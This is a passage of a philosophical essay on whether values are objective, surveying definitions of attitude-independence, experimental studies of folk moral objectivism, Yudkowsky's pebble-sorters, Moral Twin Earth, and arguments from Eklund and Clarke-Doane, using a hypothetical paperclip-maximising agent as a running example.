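The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another definition, by Elizabeth Tropman (2018). The fact that something has a moral property is objective if it doesn't depend *only* on an actual or hypothetical agent's attitudes towards the thing, or on the agent's beliefs or attitudes about its having the property. The word "only" lets utilitarianism count as objective, because which act is right depends on a comparison with the other available acts as well as on happiness. However, the definition seems too broad. Suppose an act were wrong whenever the king disapproved of it and it cost somebody money. Its wrongness would count as objective because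 it wouldn't depend only on the king's disapproval, but few realists would consider this theory a form of realism.

### "Would it still be bad if we all approved?"

People often test for attitude-independence by imagining different attitudes. Most of us want to say that torture would still be bad if everyone came to approve of it, which seems to show that our disapproval isn't what makes it bad. The nugget's price does depend on attitudes, because gold would be worth less if everyone valued it less.

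But some attitude-based theories pass. Compare two of them:

- **Flexible theory:** something is bad in a possible world if the people *in that world* disapprove of it.
- **Fixed theory:** something is bad in any possible world if the people *in the actual world* disapprove of it.

Now imagine a world called Arena, in which everyone approves of torture, victims included. According to the flexible theory, torture in Arena isn't bad. According to the fixed theory, it is, because we disapprove of it and our attitudes set the standard for every world. The fixed theory passes the test even though attitudes are still doing all the work. (Similarly, we can imagine a world in which Napoleon is a giant and ask who there is taller than Napoleon actually was. The standard doesn't move when we imagine a different Napoleon, but it still comes from Napoleon.)

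Rønnow-Rasmussen calls a theory of this kind Proper Actualism and admits that its plausibility may be hard to see. An obvious worry is why our world should be privileged. He contrasts it with a theory on which value stays fixed only from the valuer's point of view. I can value something in every possible world, including worlds where I don't care about it, but a detached observer would see that other people's preferences fix value differently. A philosopher in Arena could tell us that torture would still be fine even if everybody hated it.

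The paperclip agent could pass the test too. It could say that Factory would be the best world even if its builders had made it hate paperclips, which would be consistent with its refusing a pill that changed its goal. Each of the three agents can say the same about its own ranking, so passing the test doesn't show that one of the rankings is privileged.

Some noncognitivists would give the same answer. Simon Blackburn's "quasi-realism" is an attempt to justify talking as realists do without accepting their metaphysics. A quasi-realist can say that stealing would be wrong even if we had a different attitude towards it, and thereby express disapproval of stealing in those imagined circumstances too. The claim would then be a first-order one, although it sounds second-order.

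The test also goes wrong in the other direction. If Anna had wanted Ben to keep her letters, keeping them would have frustrated no desire, so it would not have been bad according to preference utilitarianism. The theory therefore seems to fail the test, even though its principle that frustrating desires is bad stays the same whatever Anna wants.

Rønnow-Rasmussen makes a related point about the thesis that a thing's final value is the same in every possible world. Someone can reject this thesis without being a subjectivist. An objectivist could think that the *Mona Lisa* would have had no value if Leonardo had painted it in other colours. Value can vary between worlds because the object varies, even if attitudes play no part. To find out whether attitudes make suffering bad, we need to know what explains its badness, not just the circumstances in which it would be bad.

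### Objective but not the same for everyone

Even if a value is attitude-independent, it might not apply to everybody. Absolutists hold that moral claims are true or false without being relative to any person or group, and relativists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that this question is separate from whether values are objective, so values could be both absolute and objective, only one of the two, or neither.

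| | The same values apply to everyone | Different values apply to different groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitudes don't make the claims true | "Agony is bad, whoever you are and whatever anyone thinks." | "Warriors should seek glory and farmers should seek peace, because that is how the universe is." |
| Attitudes make the claims true | "Good things are those that one ideal observer would approve of." | "Good things are those that the speaker's society approves of." |

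Suppose it were a basic fact that every agent ought to promote whatever its makers or its evolution equipped it to promote. Then the paperclip agent ought to make paperclips, even if it lost interest in them, and something similar might hold for the other two agents. Each ranking could be correct for its own agent, independently of anyone's attitudes, and no ranking would be privileged. I know of no reason to believe in such a universe, but the idea is consistent, so attitude-independence alone doesn't guarantee a ranking that is correct for every agent.

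Attitude-independence may not be necessary for objectivity either. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) distinguishes it from "standpoint-invariance" and uses the latter to develop an account of objectivity on which our attitudes still explain moral truths. If a ranking held from every standpoint, including the paperclip agent's, it could be correct for everyone without being attitude-independent.

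### Rosen's doubt

Gideon Rosen argued in 1994 that the contrast between objective and subjective might not mark a real difference. The contrast is easy to express in metaphors, as when Michael Dummett compared one kind of inquiry to astronomy or exploration and the other to sculpture or imaginative writing. But Rosen found that every attempt to state the principle behind such metaphors failed, and he concluded that "there is ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss."

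Rosen's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, applies even to prices. Take the claim that a certain nugget was worth the same as a certain piece of paper at noon on 1 January 2014 in the United States. An anthropologist from another world could investigate this as she would anything else, and she would discover the answer by studying what people there thought and did. The price depends on facts about minds, but those are facts too, and Rosen sees no reason to think this makes the price less objective.

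The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective* replies that being discoverable isn't enough to make something objective, because people can also make discoveries about things that others invented. We could discover that a cook in Australia, not New Zealand, invented the pavlova, even though the pavlova is an invention and the chemical composition of Jupiter is not. The entry also imagines a universe like the one Bishop Berkeley believed in, which contains only minds and their ideas. An angel there could discover that Fred is perceiving a table, although the table is only an idea in Fred's mind.

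One solution would be to treat subjectivity as relative, so that "Fred is in pain" is subjectively true for Fred and objectively true for everyone else. The entry describes this as coherent but unattractive, because philosophers have usually treated mind-dependence as absolute.

I think the reply succeeds against the anthropologist argument, but it doesn't supply the principle Rosen was looking for. The distinction still matters for the three agents. Suppose the paperclip agent is the anthropologist and discovers that humans care far more about suffering than about paperclips. If human attitudes are all that make suffering matter more, the agent now knows everything there is to know on the subject, and it has learned only about humans. If realism is true, there is a further fact the agent may have missed, and its own ranking may be mistaken.

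Some philosophers leave independence out of the definition of realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) requires only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, and notes that some accounts add independence from human thought and practice. This definition may be convenient, but people who adopt it still have to say whether the moral facts would bind a paperclip agent.

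Dasgupta instead calls a judgement subjective if its truth depends on a point of view, which needn't be mental. For example, whether the salt is to the right of the pepper depends on where I am sitting. He finds a second kind of subjectivity in our choice of concepts. In football, whether a striker is offside depends only on where the players are, but people invented the category of being offside. By contrast, he suggests that nobody invented the category of negative charge.

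As with "offside", no one's attitudes affect whether "contains more paperclips" or "contains less suffering" applies to a world. The three agents disagree about which of these descriptions should guide a choice. Dasgupta argues that objectivity consists in normative facts that nothing else can explain. He doesn't believe in such facts, so he concludes that there is no objectivity. If he is right about what objectivity is, anyone who rejects objective values because irreducible normative facts seem too strange should also give up objectivity about electrons.

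### Cuneo's account

In *Moral Stance-Independence*, Cuneo defines a fact as stance-independent, roughly, if it has a full metaphysical explanation that involves no stances. A stance is any attitudinal state or activity, actual or counterfactual. This definition works in the cases where the test of imagining different attitudes fails. On the fixed theory, torture is bad in Arena, but the explanation involves our disapproval, so its badness is not stance-independent. An ideal observer theory also fails to be stance-independent, because imaginary approval counts as a stance.

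Cuneo defends realism by arguing that fundamental moral facts have "essence explanations", which appeal to what the things in question are. A triangle has three sides because of what it is to be a triangle, whether or not anyone approves. A realist could say that agony is bad because of what agony is. *The Moral Universe*, by Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, also uses grounding and essence, as part of an approach called "post-modal" metaphysics. Philosophers who take this approach ask what makes something the case, not only in which possible worlds it would be the case.

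Preference utilitarianism is also a problem for this definition. A full explanation of why frustrating Anna's desire is bad has to mention her desire, which is an attitudinal state. If any mention of a stance is disqualifying, preference utilitarianism isn't stance-independent, and neither is hedonism if pleasure consists partly in liking an experience. Cuneo offers the definition only as a rough one, and we could repair it by allowing stances in what we are evaluating but not in the explanation of why it has its value.

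A harder problem is that the paperclip agent could use the same form of explanation and claim that paperclips are good because of what they are, regardless of anyone's attitudes. A realist who wants to reject this claim needs a reason to think that agony is bad by its nature but paperclips are not good by theirs.

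## What people and philosophers mean when they call a value objective

Both sides of the dispute over objective values appeal to what ordinary people think. Mackie's error theory, on the usual reading, needs the premise that people claim objective truth when they make ordinary moral judgements. Without that premise, he might still be right that there are no objective values, but "torture is wrong" could be true in whatever more modest sense people intend. Hopster notes that the error theorist must assume specifically that ordinary moral talk commits speakers to attitude-independence.

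Many realists draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation. They argue that if morality seems objective to us, we should believe that it is until somebody gives us a good reason not to. The realist David Brink says realism should be our "metaethical starting point".

For a long time, philosophers on both sides relied on their own impressions of what people think. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) points out that claims about what people think are empirical, so psychologists can test them.

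### Asking people about disagreement

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how strongly they agreed with each statement and said whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then picked a few statements that each student felt strongly about and said that another participant had disagreed. The student had to decide whether the other person was surely mistaken or possibly neither of them was.

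Students scored 3 if they called a statement true or false and said the person who disagreed was mistaken, 1 if they called it an opinion and said neither person need be mistaken, and 2 if they gave a mixture of these answers. The average scores were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, with 76 students, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer, rather than whether the statement was true, false or an opinion. 70% of the responses about ethics got the top score, compared with half in the first experiment.

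The answers behind these averages varied widely between issues. In the second experiment, 83% of students thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is wrong. About half thought so about whether giving anonymously to charity is good, and only 17% about whether assisted death is permissible. Strength of opinion doesn't fully explain these differences, because the students agreed slightly more strongly with the statement about charity than with the one about robbery. Only nine of the 76 students gave the same answer for all eight ethical statements.

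Perhaps some students didn't see assisted death or abortion as a moral issue. Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues (2013) checked this by repeating the study and letting participants decide which statements were moral. According to Hopster, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15% of cases, compared with 60% to 85% for the bank robbery. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019), a review of the field, gives a range of 5% to 85% across this study and a follow-up.

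Philosophers have usually assumed that all moral sentences make the same kind of claim. The review suggests instead that sentences about murder might make claims about objective facts while sentences about smoking in public places do not. Error theory could then be true of some everyday moral judgements and false of others.

### Disagreeing with an alien

The participants in these studies were disagreeing with people much like themselves, and Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that this explained many of the objectivist answers. If one person says January is a winter month and another denies it, we naturally assume one of them is wrong. Once we learn that the second person lives in Australia, where January is a summer month, we see that both can be right.

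In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York considered two crimes. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and another person thinks it is permissible. For some students, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

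A Pentar is therefore much like the paperclip agent, except that it has at least one opinion about what is permissible, and pentagons are its main goal rather than its only one.

The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two people must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Hopster concludes that people tend to be "cultural absolutists, but galactic relativists". That is slightly too simple, since the Mamilon average is close to the midpoint of 4 and the ratings from students who read about Pentars varied widely.

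Sarkissian and colleagues ran five more studies, which rule out some simple explanations:

- The pattern wasn't peculiar to Americans, because 151 students in Singapore showed it too, though more weakly.
- It wasn't an oversight. When 61 students judged all three cases side by side, they still gave different answers (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7).
- It depended on who was judging the crime. In a study of 118 students, it made little difference overall whether the criminal was American or Algerian.
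- The participants weren't relativists about everything. Students at Duke University averaged 5.5 when a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about matters such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, but only 3.3 when they disagreed about moral cases.

In the last study, 90 Duke students judged disagreements with a Mamilon. When the disagreement was moral, they tended to deny that at least one belief must be incorrect (2.9), but leaned towards saying that at least one person must lack a good reason for their belief (4.4). For factual disagreements, the pattern was reversed. So the students were distinguishing truth from justification, and in moral disagreements they were more willing to grant both sides truth than justification.

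It is less clear what the students thought about the Pentar. They may have assumed that the Pentar used "permissible" to mean something like "no worse for pentagons". It would then be talking past the classmate, as Yudkowsky thinks the paperclip agent would with us, and both could be right even if killing the child is objectively wrong. This probably isn't the whole explanation. Hopster describes work by Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe in which people said that the two speakers in some moral conflicts really disagreed, but that neither had to be incorrect. But nobody asked the students whether pentagons matter as much as children, so we can't infer that they would have approved of the Pentar's ranking.

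Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, propose that people are objectivists about harmful acts that they see as unjust. Horace's crime is about as unjust as harm can be, so the Pentar result directly challenges this proposal. Sousa and his colleagues could try to show that the students didn't imagine the alien judging the same unjust act.

### One truth or an independent truth?

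Even if we take the answers at face value, "at least one of them must be wrong" tests whether people believe in a single truth, not whether they think that truth is independent of attitudes. If two shoppers disagree about the price of a loaf, at least one of them is wrong, yet the price depends on what people think and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this criticism of many of the studies, saying that they examine absolutism instead of objectivism.

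Here is what four different theories imply about the experiments:

| What makes an act wrong | Two classmates disagree | A classmate and a Pentar disagree | Attitude-independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts that are the same for everyone, whatever anyone thinks | One is wrong | One is wrong | Yes |
| The disapproval of one ideal observer | One is wrong | One is wrong | No |
| The disapproval of the judge's own society | One is wrong | Both can be right | No |
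| Facts that differ between species, whatever anyone thinks | One is wrong | Both can be right | Yes |

If the experimenter asks only about classmates, all four theories imply the same answer. Adding the Pentar separates the top two theories from the bottom two, but each pair still contains one attitude-independent theory and one that isn't. An error theorist thinks everyone in these disagreements is wrong, so she would strongly agree that at least one of them is, and the experimenter would count her as an objectivist.

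Goodwin and Darley's own data show signs of the problem. In their second experiment, 86% of students said there could be a correct answer about whether it is wrong to drive through a red light, slightly more than said so about robbing a bank. Presumably they didn't think red would mean "stop" regardless of what anyone thought. The most objectivist participants, averaging 2.95 out of 3, were 12 people who based their ethics on God and either denied or weren't sure that there could be right and wrong without him. If acts are wrong because God forbids them, their wrongness depends on an attitude, though not a human one.

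*The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism* (2019) accepts the mismatch but argues that the findings still challenge arguments for moral realism. The findings may be more useful for the question about the three agents. A privileged ranking would be correct for every agent, so the relevant question is whether people think a single truth extends to creatures with entirely different ends. The Pentar study comes close to testing this, and its participants leaned towards thinking it does not.

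### A more careful questionnaire

In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried to measure belief in attitude-independence directly. They first explained the difference between judging that something is wrong and making a claim about the nature of morality, then tested whether participants had understood it. They excluded 55 of their 172 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or copying explanations from Wikipedia, which left 67 online workers and 50 students. Nearly all of them answered a question about the distinction correctly on the first attempt, but only 69% of the online workers and 35% of the students sorted all 14 example sentences correctly on the first attempt.

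Participants chose between descriptions of the main metaethical theories. They also picked a metaphor for moral facts (such as "discovered", "cultural inventions" or "illusions") and said whether morality was most like science, religion, social convention, taste, superstition or exclamations such as "Yeah!". In other tasks, they interpreted disagreements about an unspecified act and about concrete statements they had classed as moral. Anyone who thought that one of two people from the same culture must be wrong then considered a case with people from different cultures. Those who still thought one person must be wrong considered a case in which God had given the two people different commands.

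Only 23% of answers about morality in general and 11% of answers about particular statements were realist, even counting belief in divine commands as realism. The most popular views were that morality depends on one's culture (36% in general and 24% for particular statements) or on the individual (25% and 42%). Half of the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist.

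Pölzler and Wright then scored their data the way earlier studies had, counting anyone as a realist who thought that one of two people from the same culture who disagree must be wrong. For particular statements, the share of realist answers rose from 11% to 40%. This is good evidence that the earlier studies had counted many cultural relativists as objectivists.

Their own design may be biased in the other direction, because most of the tasks offered two realist answers and four anti-realist ones, so someone choosing at random would look like an anti-realist two times out of three. They reply that in a separate study, most answers to their disagreement tasks about scientific statements were realist, which wouldn't have happened if people had answered at random. They admit that they didn't ask about extreme cases such as murder, but they did ask about racial discrimination in hiring. Only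 2% of those answers were realist, whereas 79% of the students in Goodwin and Darley's second experiment had said there could be a correct answer about racial discrimination. Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds about racism that much in eleven years, so most of the gap presumably comes from differences in the questions.

Another worry is that people who have just had a lesson in metaethics no longer express the ordinary view. Brink wrote in 1989 that his appeal to common sense was about what moral thought and practice presuppose, not about how people would answer a Gallup poll. Someone might argue about euthanasia as if it had a correct answer, and then tick a box saying that it is all a matter of opinion. Pölzler and Wright respond that without some explanation people may have no definite view to measure, and that realists have offered little evidence about these presuppositions.

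The way people talk and reason about morality gives mixed evidence on whether they treat values as objective. Hopster mentions that we state moral claims in the same grammatical form as factual ones and deliberate as though we could get the answer wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we seem unwilling to defer to experts when we form moral views, which would be odd if we thought of morality as a matter of ordinary fact.

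The earlier view persists despite Pölzler and Wright's result. Moss (2025) describes research suggesting that people are pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and disagree with one another about which are which.

### What a count of opinions can show

Philosophers seem more sympathetic to realism. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards moral anti-realism. But the survey didn't define either term, and philosophers use "realism" in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Crispin Wright's complaint that a philosopher who declares herself a realist has probably "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". Some of the 62% may have meant only that some moral claims are true. Even a firm realist can think that different values hold for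 different agents, so we can't infer from the figure how many philosophers believe in a privileged ranking.

Surveys of ordinary people are most relevant to claims about what moral judgements mean. If people who call torture wrong aren't claiming that it is wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes, Mackie's premise about ordinary judgements is false, even if his arguments against objective values are good. The experiments make that premise look doubtful as a claim about *all* moral judgements, but they don't refute it for judgements about murder or cruelty, where people give their most objectivist answers and the wording of the question has mattered a lot.

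Surveys are much weaker evidence about whether any values are in fact objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with physics. Many people expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving, when it actually travels in a straight line, but nobody treats their mistake as evidence against Newton's laws.

There is also some evidence about why people have these intuitions. According to Pölzler and Wright's review, experimenters have made people more objectivist by telling them that others agree with them, disgusting them and reminding them of death, although it is unclear how well some of these results replicate. Disgust and thoughts of death have no obvious connection with whether values are objective. If they cause someone to believe in objective values, that belief is poor evidence that such values exist. Disbelief with similar causes is equally poor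 evidence that they don't.

Philosophers have at least studied the arguments, so a 62% majority gives an outsider some reason to take realism seriously. But the review notes that irrelevant factors have influenced philosophers' intuitions on other subjects too, and the percentage doesn't show which arguments persuaded them.

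## Whether anything could single out one ranking as the correct one

Some evaluations are matters of fact, whatever one believes about objective values. If a flower show gives its prize to the tallest sunflower, even a judge who hates sunflowers can find the winner with a tape measure. Mackie accepts this in *Ethics*, where his examples include grading apples, judging sheepdog trials and marking exams. Once a standard is definite enough, it is true or false that one apple meets it better than another. He also accepts that a standard can suit a purpose well or badly. A sheepdog trial that rewarded the glossiest coat would not help a shepherd. Mackie denies only that some standard or purpose is correct regardless of what anyone wants.

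"More paperclips" is as definite a standard as "taller", and "more pleasure" and "less suffering" are too, if we can count pleasure and suffering in units. There are six ways to rank Carnival, Garden and Factory without ties. Our three agents hold three of these rankings, and the other three are held by agents who want the opposite: less pleasure, more suffering or fewer paperclips. Each ranking, including the sadist's, is therefore factual relative to some standard.

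These rankings don't need minds either. Mathematicians treat an ordering as a set of pairs, and the pair (Garden, Carnival) belongs to the ordering "contains less suffering than" because 0 is less than 40. If numbers exist whatever anyone thinks, so does this ordering. (Philosophers who doubt that abstract objects exist can say instead that Garden would contain less suffering than Carnival whatever anyone preferred.)

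A factual, mind-independent ranking is therefore easy to find, and the paperclip agent has one too. The dispute is about whether any ranking is privileged, and a ranking isn't privileged just because it exists.

### Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's 2008 parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species whose passion is making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a heap correct. Their ancestors built heaps of 91 pebbles, but over the centuries the best-educated came to feel that 91 was wrong. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

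Readers can work out, though the pebble-sorters haven't, that heaps are correct when they contain a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect, and the "Heap Relativists" are mistaken to think that opinions about 91 are only fashion. The disputes have right answers and the species has made real progress, but a human who understood all this would still have no wish to sort pebbles. The pebble-sorters, however, expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to see that a heap of 8 is absurd.

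*The Meaning of Right*, from the same year, gives a similar account of human morality. Yudkowsky thinks "right" stands for an enormous calculation that evaluates a situation by whether the child survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and so on. The calculation also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Nobody could write all of it down, and people can be wrong about its results.

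In Yudkowsky's view, the calculation that determines what is right doesn't depend on who is judging. He compares two ways of understanding "sexy": as a relation between an admirer and the person admired, or as one particular sense of sexiness applied to everybody. He treats "right" in the second way, so if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right.

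On Yudkowsky's view, as on the fixed theory, torture is bad even in Arena. But the fixed theory explains that badness by our disapproval, while Yudkowsky explains it by what happens to the victims. For him, human psychology explains only why we have a word for that kind of badness.

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky invents the word "clippyflurph" for what the paperclip agent calculates, because the agent has no view about what is right. The agent is correct when it concludes that turning people into paperclips has more clippyflurph than sparing them. It should still spare them, in our sense of "should", but that fact doesn't influence it.

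One objection is that the paperclip agent could make the same claims about its own word. It could say that making paperclips is clippyflurph whatever anyone thinks, and that humans are failing to do what is clippyflurph. The objector then asks why our ranking is *really* better. Yudkowsky replies that "really better" must have some meaning, and that spelling it out will give us yet another ordering, which will probably also put life above paperclips. He responds in much the same way to the charge that our values are arbitrary. "Arbitrary" means lacking a justification, and by the standard we use for justifications, the paperclip agent's goal is the one that lacks it.

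This is a good reply to someone who thinks we must stop calling suffering bad once we learn that other minds could have other standards. But it doesn't single out one ranking as correct. On Yudkowsky's account, "The paperclip agent should spare people" is true, so in a sense our ranking covers every agent, but so does the paperclip agent's, in the same sense. Yudkowsky accepts this limitation. He says he can't provide arguments that would persuade any possible mind, and asks what good an external morality would do. If a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, we would still have to decide whether to obey it.

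His account also has the awkward result that the pleasure agent and the suffering agent aren't giving rival answers to one question when one calls Carnival better and the other calls Garden better. In his example, people arguing about how to share a pie fairly may have reasoned badly from a shared standard or got the facts wrong, or they may be using "fair" for different standards, in which case they simply want different things. Yudkowsky hopes that most human disputes are not of this last sort, because human minds are so alike. But the two agents' dispute is, since neither has made a mistake and no argument would change what either ultimately cares about.

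### Moral Twin Earth

That is hard to believe, and a well-known thought experiment relies on this. It adapts a story by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and a local says "No, water is XYZ", both are right, because they use "water" for different liquids.

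Richard Boyd, a naturalist realist, thought moral words similarly refer to whatever properties causally regulate our use of them. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple example. If our practices of praise and blame respond to whether acts maximise happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, imagine a planet where people use "right" much as we do, to praise and blame one another and to decide what to do. But there, strict duties regulate the use of the word, instead of happiness. Suppose an ambassador from Earth says that it is right to break a promise whenever this makes people slightly happier, and her host says that it is wrong. On Boyd's theory they are both right, like the two people talking about water. Yet they seem to disagree. The argument against Boyd is therefore:

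- If Boyd is right, "right" refers to one property on Earth and another on Moral Twin Earth.
- If the word refers to different properties, the ambassador and her host don't really disagree.
- They do really disagree.
- So Boyd is wrong.

The problem may affect many other theories. As Freiman (2014) explains in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, the thought experiment is supposed to show that if a naturalist theory gives moral words definite enough meanings, it makes the moral facts differ between worlds with the same relevant natural facts.

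Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, objects that Horgan and Timmons leave too much detail out of the story for us to judge it. Jorn Sonderholm argued that our intuitions about it are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons answered him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Geirsson (2005), in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, thinks that Boyd's theory is false but that this argument doesn't show it. Other realists accept that the ambassador and her host don't disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* rejects.

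The weakest step is probably the second. Suppose two people share an office, and one wants the window open for fresh air while the other wants it closed to stay warm. They disagree about what to do, and they can't both have their way, but neither has to say anything false. The ambassador and her host may disagree like this about what to do with promises, even if each is right about the property their own word refers to. This fits Khoo and Knobe's finding that people see some moral conflicts as real disagreements in which neither side has to be incorrect.

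This response may save Boyd's view, but it doesn't support a privileged ranking. The office workers' disagreement about the window gives no reason to think that either of them has the correct preference. For one planet's ranking to be privileged, either people on both planets must be talking about the same property after all, so that at least one group is wrong about it, or one planet's property must have a status that the other's lacks.

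### Alternative normative concepts

Matti Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) extends the problem to non-naturalist realists. Its target is "ardent realism". Drake's (2020) *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"* describes this position as motivated by the view that reality itself values certain ways of valuing and acting. An ardent realist therefore wants reality itself to privilege one ranking, and the truth of some sentences containing "ought" would not be enough.

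Eklund starts from a concept's "normative role", roughly what people do with the concept once they have applied it. The role of "ought", for example, may be to settle deliberation and support criticism of people who don't act as they ought. He then asks whether two concepts could have the same role but apply to different things.

Suppose one community decides what to do using the concept "ought", which applies to whatever reduces suffering, and another uses "ought*", which applies to whatever produces paperclips. If it is an attitude-independent fact that everyone ought to relieve suffering, it seems equally attitude-independent that everyone ought* to make paperclips. The first community can correctly say that its concept is the one people ought to use, but the second can just as correctly say that people ought* to use "ought*".

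The same difficulty could arise for a single person. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, considers someone who knows that she ought to do one thing and that she ought\* to do another, when she can't do both. More information about either won't help, because she already knows both facts. She seems to face a further question about which concept to follow. But if she asks which she ought to follow, the answer is trivially "ought", and likewise "ought\*" if she asks which she ought\* to follow.

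One solution is that a concept's role determines what it refers to. Then "ought" and "ought*" can't refer to different properties, because everybody who uses a concept to settle what to do is talking about the same property. The paperclip community has false beliefs about that property. On Moral Twin Earth, the ambassador and her host would be talking about the same thing too. Eklund thinks the ardent realist needs something like this.

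This would give us a privileged ranking only if the role picked out one property even when fully informed speakers consistently applied their word to something else. It is unclear what could make that true. If everyone in the paperclip community knows all the facts and still calls making paperclips what they ought* to do, we would normally conclude that this is what their word means.

McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that such a theory of reference does nothing to secure ardent realism. If the role selected the production of paperclips, the suffering agent would say something false every time she said that she ought to relieve someone's pain. She would probably conclude that "ought" was a bad word for her purposes and find another, rather than conclude that reality favors making paperclips. McPherson thinks the ardent realist can answer Eklund's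 main challenge without this theory, but the realist would then need to explain what makes one concept privileged, apart from how its reference is fixed.

### Realism without objectivity

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane reaches a related conclusion by way of geometry, starting with Euclid's Parallel Postulate. The postulate says that if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines eventually meet on that side. This is true in Euclid's geometry, but in hyperbolic geometry, which is just as consistent, the lines may never meet. Physicists can investigate which geometry fits the space around us, but in pure mathematics there seems to be nothing to settle except which geometry we are talking about.

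A realist about mathematics can accept this by believing in both structures. Clarke-Doane calls this pluralism, and in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024) he connects it with the idea that God created "a unique set of…integers, but myriad variations on other structures". *Intuition and Observation* (2023) distinguishes realism, the idea that there is an independent reality, from objectivity, in the sense that when two people disagree, only one of them can be right. Pluralism gives us realism without objectivity, because the more structures there are, the easier it is for everybody to be right about one of them.

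Orderings of worlds look much like geometries. Carnival is better than Garden by the pleasure ordering and worse by the suffering ordering, whatever anyone thinks. In geometry, there would be no further question to answer. But someone who has to create one of the two worlds could know both facts and still not know which to create.

In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane extends G. E. Moore's Open Question Argument. Moore held that however fully we describe something in natural terms, such as by saying that it maximises pleasure, it remains an open question whether it is good. Clarke-Doane adds that even when we know what is good, it remains an open question what to do. He concludes that the facts, including the normative facts, do not settle practical questions. Those questions still need a single answer, unlike the question of whether the Parallel Postulate is true, so he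 sees a tension between realism and objectivity.

However, we may have to settle on one answer to a question even when no answer is the correct one. A family that can afford only one holiday has to choose between the mountains and the sea, but there may be no fact about which is the right choice. Similarly, the suffering agent can create only one world, but she can create Garden without believing that the pleasure agent would be making a mistake by creating Carnival. So practical questions can be objective in Clarke-Doane's sense even if no ranking is privileged.

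The realist could also reject the comparison with geometry by saying that there is only one property of being good, and that "contains more paperclips than" is an ordering but not an ordering of value. This answers pluralism, but it doesn't answer the question about what to do. Answering that too would require a fact that leaves no such question open. Given such a fact, somebody who said "I know that Garden is better, in the only sense there is, but should I choose it?" would have to be confused, like someone who knew that a figure was a triangle and wondered whether it had three sides.

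### Could nature or authority break the tie?

Perhaps some properties are objectively more natural than others. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that they are, and that our words tend to refer to the more natural ones. Being green, for example, is more natural than being green until 2030 and blue afterwards, although every green leaf we have seen so far fits both descriptions. If rightness were a highly natural property, people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth might both be referring to it when they use the word "right", even though they apply the word differently.

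This could explain how they talk about the same thing, but not why anybody should promote it. Negative charge is about as natural as a property can be. An agent that wanted as much negative charge as possible wouldn't have a better goal than the suffering agent just because physicists find charge more fundamental than pain. A realist could say that only some natural properties matter, such as those of experiences, but then she is relying on a judgement about what matters, not on naturalness.

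Other realists would say that one ranking has authority over every agent and that nothing further explains why. If true, this would be enough to make that ranking the correct one, and the paperclip agent would be wrong to ignore it.

The paperclip agent can reply that its own ranking has authority*. The realist can dismiss this reply, because anyone can define a starred term to suit their own view. A man who predicts the weather from tea leaves can say that they give him evidence*, but this doesn't make them as good as a barometer. The comparison helps the realist only up to a point, because the man's forecasts will still turn out wrong, even if he calls them accurate*. The paperclip agent has no comparable failure, since it predicts the world correctly and gets exactly what it wants.

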